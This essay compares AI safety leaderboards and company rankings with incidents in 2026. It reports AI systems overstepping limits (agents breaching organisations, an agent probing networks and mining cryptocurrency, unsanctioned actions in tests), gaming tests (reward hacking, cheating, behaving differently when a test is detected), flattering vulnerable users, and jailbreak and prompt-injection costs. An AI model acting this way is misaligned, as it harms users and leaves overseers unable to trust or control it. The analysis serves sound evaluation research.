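Grok 4.3 scored 0.87 on HELM Safety, but xAI got an F for current harms in the same edition of FLI's index. The results differ because HELM Safety tests written replies, while the scandal over Grok concerned images. According to reports FLI cites, Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour on the social network X over one 24-hour period in January 2026. Researchers estimated that it made about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including about 23,000 that depicted children.

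xAI's first response was to warn that users who made illegal content would face consequences. On 15 January, it announced that Grok's account on X could no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Later investigations found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and then post them on X.

This is a gap in HELM's coverage and doesn't show that the score was wrong. A model can refuse to write instructions for a bomb while an image tool from the same company edits photos of strangers to remove their clothes. xAI also chose to let users edit photographs of real people, and no set of text prompts would test that product decision.

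However, the model leaderboards contained some warning signs. In November 2025, xAI had the lowest AIR-Bench score of seven developers, although its HELM Safety average looked respectable. Grok 4.3 later refused almost no requests for erotic content in AIR-BENCH Live. Writing erotica about adults is much less serious than making sexual images of children, but a customer who looked only at the composite scores would have missed this weakness.

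### The lawsuits over chatbots

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.97 on HELM Safety, while several families are suing the company over deaths. FLI lists the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents say ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. They allege that OpenAI deliberately removed long-standing protections in the weeks and months before he died. In another case, a Texas couple say ChatGPT told their 19-year-old son it was safe to combine two drugs, and that he died of an overdose. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that the company has since updated the version he used.

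These are allegations about earlier models, so they can't show that GPT-5.5's score was wrong. They also involve a different setting from HELM Safety, where most prompts are single requests, whereas someone in distress may talk to a chatbot every day for months.

In a lawsuit against Google, Joel Gavalas alleges that Gemini drove his 36-year-old son to suicide by acting as if it were in a romantic relationship with him. Google replied that Gemini had made clear that it was an AI and had referred the son to a crisis hotline many times. If both accounts are accurate, Gemini repeatedly gave the recommended reply during a conversation that was harmful overall. A test that scored one reply at a time could have given each of those replies full marks.

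One of FLI's reviewers said that some of the largest harms so far, including suicides and psychosis, arguably arise because models are too eager to please. A refusal test can miss a model that agrees too readily with a vulnerable person. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it was too flattering. The company told FLI that it has run "dynamic" mental-health tests before release since GPT-5.3, but HELM Safety has no comparable test.

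Harm can also come from a company's failure to act, not just from what its model writes. In the Tumbler Ridge case, people at OpenAI had noticed the danger, but the company did not tell the police. A model leaderboard can't measure that kind of failure, but a company scorecard could if it included a criterion for when a company contacts the police.

### Anthropic's breaches during testing

Anthropic came first in FLI's July 2026 edition. Later that month, it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations that it had misconfigured. FLI's evidence predates the disclosure, so its reviewers graded Anthropic without knowing about the breaches.

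The setting again differed from the one that leaderboards test, because these models were working as agents in what should have been a closed test environment, not answering the public. Anthropic's good scores for refusing harmful requests therefore don't conflict with the breaches. Its first place might still mislead a reader who took it as a sign that Anthropic keeps its own models under control.

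FLI's grades for individual domains were a better guide than the rank. Anthropic got a D+ for existential safety, which covers how companies monitor and control models in internal use. In the same edition, FLI warned that companies weren't examining the risks of internal use closely enough. The reviewers had pointed to roughly the right weakness, although the overall C+ didn't show it.

Other companies have had similar problems. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that, in an incident at the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI's models became fixated on solving a cybersecurity test and tried to get information about the test itself. FLI's list includes ROME, an Alibaba agent that began probing internal networks during training and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, without being told to. A firewall caught the activity, and Alibaba's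 researchers described it in a paper.

These three companies ranked first, second and sixth in July 2026. FLI's list has no such incident for xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral. Those companies may have had none, but they may also have run fewer agents, failed to notice a problem or kept it to themselves. All three known cases are public partly through the companies' own reports, so counting them would penalise openness.

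The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provides a measure that doesn't depend on companies reporting their own mistakes. In July 2026, it reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. This fits badly with Anthropic's first-place ranking. However, the safeguards were off, so the result shows what the model tends to do without the protections customers would normally have. The count also isn't adjusted for how many runs each model had. If Mythos 5 had most of the runs, it would probably have most of the unsanctioned actions too.

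### Comparing a test with real use

All these cases involve rare events. A more direct approach is to compare how the same models behave in a safety test and in ordinary work. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) did this for six models at OpenAI. It checked whether agents made the safe choice when they met a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. For real use, it took comparable situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool (Infobae, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, 2026).

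Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models made the safe choice less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Many people worry about the opposite pattern, in which models behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

The likely reason is that the models misunderstood the test. Remarks about being tested appeared in their written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real tasks. The test was meant to check whether models would respect warnings, but some mistook it for a test of whether they would resist malicious instructions planted by an attacker. A model that makes this mistake takes the warning for a trap and ignores it.

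| What the model thought the test was for | Share of attempts in which it made the safe choice |
|---|---|
| Respecting warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| Resisting planted instructions (wrong) | 22.8% |
| All attempts | 46.1% |

Models that correctly guess an evaluation's purpose might just be better models, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its results. Telling it the correct purpose improved them substantially, and telling it the wrong purpose made them much worse.

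The experiment is stronger evidence than the overall gap. Hsu and Arnesen could only roughly match the test to real situations, so the real warnings may have been easier to handle. They also work for OpenAI and used records that outsiders can't check, and their result makes the company look good. Still, OpenAI would gain little from showing that one of its own safety tests was unreliable.

The gap matters for rankings because it differs so much between models. Suppose that model X makes the safe choice in 50% of test attempts and model Y in 65%. If X's rate is 37 points higher in real use and Y's is only 10 points higher, X will make the safe choice 87% of the time and Y 75%. A leaderboard based on the test would rank Y above X, even though X is safer in practice.

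Other models behave better when they know about a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The rate fell to 7% when the first line of the prompt mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

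This was a couple of days' work on one deliberately revealing task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It doesn't necessarily contradict the OpenAI experiment. A line about measuring agents' behaviour reveals both that there is a test and part of its purpose, and the purpose is what affected OpenAI's models.

The same post gives a possible example of a misleading score. On a benchmark that peralice's group is developing, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Yet peralice thinks the two models lie, overclaim and exploit weak grading about equally often, and that Fable 5.2, the newer one, mainly avoids the obvious traps. If so, a leaderboard built from such traps would show a threefold improvement that users wouldn't notice in ordinary work.

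Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, Kumari reports. Models could also do badly on purpose, for instance to hide a dangerous ability. OpenAI says that models get better at spotting tests with each generation, according to Infobae, so a newer model may recognise an artificial test environment that seemed realistic to an earlier one. Even a replay of a real conversation can be recognisable as a test if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers.

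Models may behave differently when they detect a test, which is a bigger problem for tests of agents than for simple refusal tests. Real users do sometimes ask a chatbot how to make a bomb, so a model that refuses in a test will probably refuse a real user who asks in the same way. A scenario in which an agent finds an unprotected password in an unusually tidy folder is much easier to recognize as a test.

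### The cost of defeating safeguards

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures how well a model's safeguards hold up against someone who keeps trying, which is closer to real misuse than a refusal rate is, though it doesn't measure misuse itself. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under identical conditions. It looked for "universal" jailbreaks, defined as attacks that succeed on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. It then estimated how much an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find one.

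| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 for all areas, $24 for cyber alone |

The top and bottom differ by a factor of more than 200. The order matches FLI's index, where Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead of Google DeepMind and xAI is well behind. FAR.AI published its results after FLI had stopped collecting evidence, so the reviewers could not have used them.

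The gaps between the companies are very different, though. On FLI's scale, Google DeepMind is only 0.27 points behind OpenAI and 1.36 points ahead of xAI. But its safeguards are much closer to xAI's. Defeating them costs at most about five times as much as defeating xAI's, while defeating OpenAI's costs at least 45 times as much as defeating Google DeepMind's. Despite this difference, FLI gave both OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C for current harms.

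Model leaderboards were a better guide on this point. All four that FLI uses put Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. A company's place in FLI's index also depends on its governance, research and what it publishes, and Google DeepMind does better on those than on safeguards. Its third place is therefore not a reliable measure of how easily a criminal could misuse Gemini.

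FAR.AI's figures have limits too. They are based on an attacker who makes little effort, and FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. The costs depend on FAR.AI's own tools and aren't market prices. Three of the four models are newer than the ones FLI graded, so only Gemini 3.1 Pro matches exactly.

For this kind of risk, the order of the top-ranked developers may not matter much. FAR.AI points out that an attacker who fails with one model will probably try another, so the public's safety depends largely on the weakest capable model. If Anthropic made its safeguards twice as hard to defeat, an attacker could still use Grok. Other developers already use defences against every weakness that FAR.AI found, so xAI and Google DeepMind could close much of the gap without new research.

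### Two other sets of tests

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker gives a more mixed picture of Google. The company's newest models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, were the most resistant to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads. Attackers succeeded against them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts, iAfrica reported. Anthropic's models were close behind, while attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time against an open model from Nvidia.

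But on the reward hacking test, a smaller Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, exploited loopholes in 62.8% of cases, even more often than Grok 4.7. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the top seven places. A single rank for Google couldn't reflect both results, especially since they come from different models. A customer who chose Google for its resistance to attackers and then used the cheaper model to write software might see more reward hacking than they expected.

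*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 models on tests that cover 94 types of risk. Anthropic's Claude models came out safest, as in FLI's index. DeepSeek's models scored close to OpenAI's, although FLI gave DeepSeek a D in December 2025 and an F in July 2026. This is partly because FLI graded the company, which publishes very little about safety. But DeepSeek V4 Pro also did poorly on most of the leaderboards that FLI used, so either the tests give conflicting results or the newer model is less safe.

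The study comes mainly from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The institute's dean, Yi Zeng, co-wrote the study and sits on FLI's review panel, so the two rankings aren't fully independent. Favouritism towards Chinese developers is possible, but it probably doesn't fully explain DeepSeek's result, since an American company came first.

Jailbreaks changed the ranking considerably in this study too. Meta's Llama models looked robust when the researchers asked for harmful things directly, but they failed at least several times as often under five kinds of attack. Claude's failure rate sometimes fell under these attacks.

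### The instructions inside products

Most people use AI models through products whose developers have added a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the user usually can't see. A model that does well on a leaderboard can still mislead people if the developer instructs it to in the system prompt. xAI, for example, instructed one of Grok's personas to act as a conspiracy theorist who believes that a secret group controls the world.

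*AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) audited the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products. Experts working with an AI model classified 3,249 instructions as protecting users or working against them. The instructions covered eight subjects, including honesty, privacy and what to do when a user is in danger. For example, an instruction never to invent facts counts as protecting users, and one never to admit to being an AI counts as working against them.

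All but one of the products had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 covered all eight subjects. About 40% had at least one problematic instruction, often alongside protective ones. Anthropic's products did best, averaging 62.3 protective instructions and almost no problematic ones, while some organisations averaged fewer than five protective ones. The average number of protective instructions more than doubled between 2024 and 2026.

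Anthropic's lead in the audit matches its place in FLI's index, but it is only weak evidence of safer behaviour, because the audit counts the instructions developers give their models and doesn't check whether the models follow them. Counting instructions also favours long prompts. A developer that trained its model to be careful with distressed users might not need to repeat this in the prompt, and would get a lower count for the same behaviour. The problematic instructions are more informative, because a developer can't easily explain away an instruction to hide from users that their personal information is shaping the answers.

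### Where the measures agree with the rankings

| Measure | Agrees with the rankings | Doesn't agree |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in 2026, against FLI's December 2025 harm grades | xAI had the lowest grade, then the image scandal | OpenAI and Anthropic had two of the three best grades, but serious alleged incidents |
| UK AI Security Institute runs | | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of 19 unsanctioned actions, with safeguards off |
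| FAR.AI's leaderboard | Same order as FLI for four companies | Google is third in FLI's index, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards are nearly as cheap to defeat as Grok's |
| Gray Swan, reward hacking | OpenAI and Anthropic lead, and xAI does badly | Gemini 3.8 Flash does worse than Grok 4.7 |
| Gray Swan, prompt injection | Anthropic is near the top | Google leads |
| *ForesightSafety Bench* | Anthropic leads | DeepSeek is close to OpenAI |
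| *AISPA* audit | Anthropic leads | |

Anthropic does well in every row except the two that cover how its models behave as agents or in military use. xAI does badly wherever it appears. The rankings are least reliable for Google, which has strong and weak models and is better at some kinds of safety than others.

Most of these measures are still tests. Only the first row concerns harm to real people, and it can't support a strong conclusion either way. The OpenAI study isn't in the table because it compared one company's models with each other. If other developers repeated it with the same test and their own records, the results would show whether the gap between testing and real use changes how companies rank. OpenAI has said it is starting to track this gap for its own models.

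### "A floor" for safety

The publishers don't claim their tests cover everything. FLI says benchmark results are a floor and its evidence probably understates the extent of harm. One of its reviewers called the current-harms domain "not a fully representative assessment". FAR.AI says its leaderboard doesn't certify any model as secure.

This is a reasonable answer to the three incident cases. If HELM Safety is only a minimum standard, then Grok's good score did not imply that its image tool was safe. A low score like that of Mistral's model would still be a useful warning, even though FLI's list includes no case of that model harming anyone.

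But the answer is less convincing as a defence of ranking. A minimum standard only separates models that pass from those that don't, so it doesn't show that the model ranked first is safer than the one ranked third. FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard for safeguards suits this purpose better than a league table. The OpenAI study also shows that a low score doesn't always mean danger, since a model may fail a test because it has misinterpreted the test's purpose.

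FLI plans to cover more of the harms that are hard to measure, such as dependence on chatbots and damage to education. This would make its grades more complete but leave fewer outcomes outside the grades to check them against. FLI could avoid this problem by asking reviewers for one grade after they see only policies and test results, and a second after they see the incidents. Researchers could then compare the first grade with what happened over the following year.
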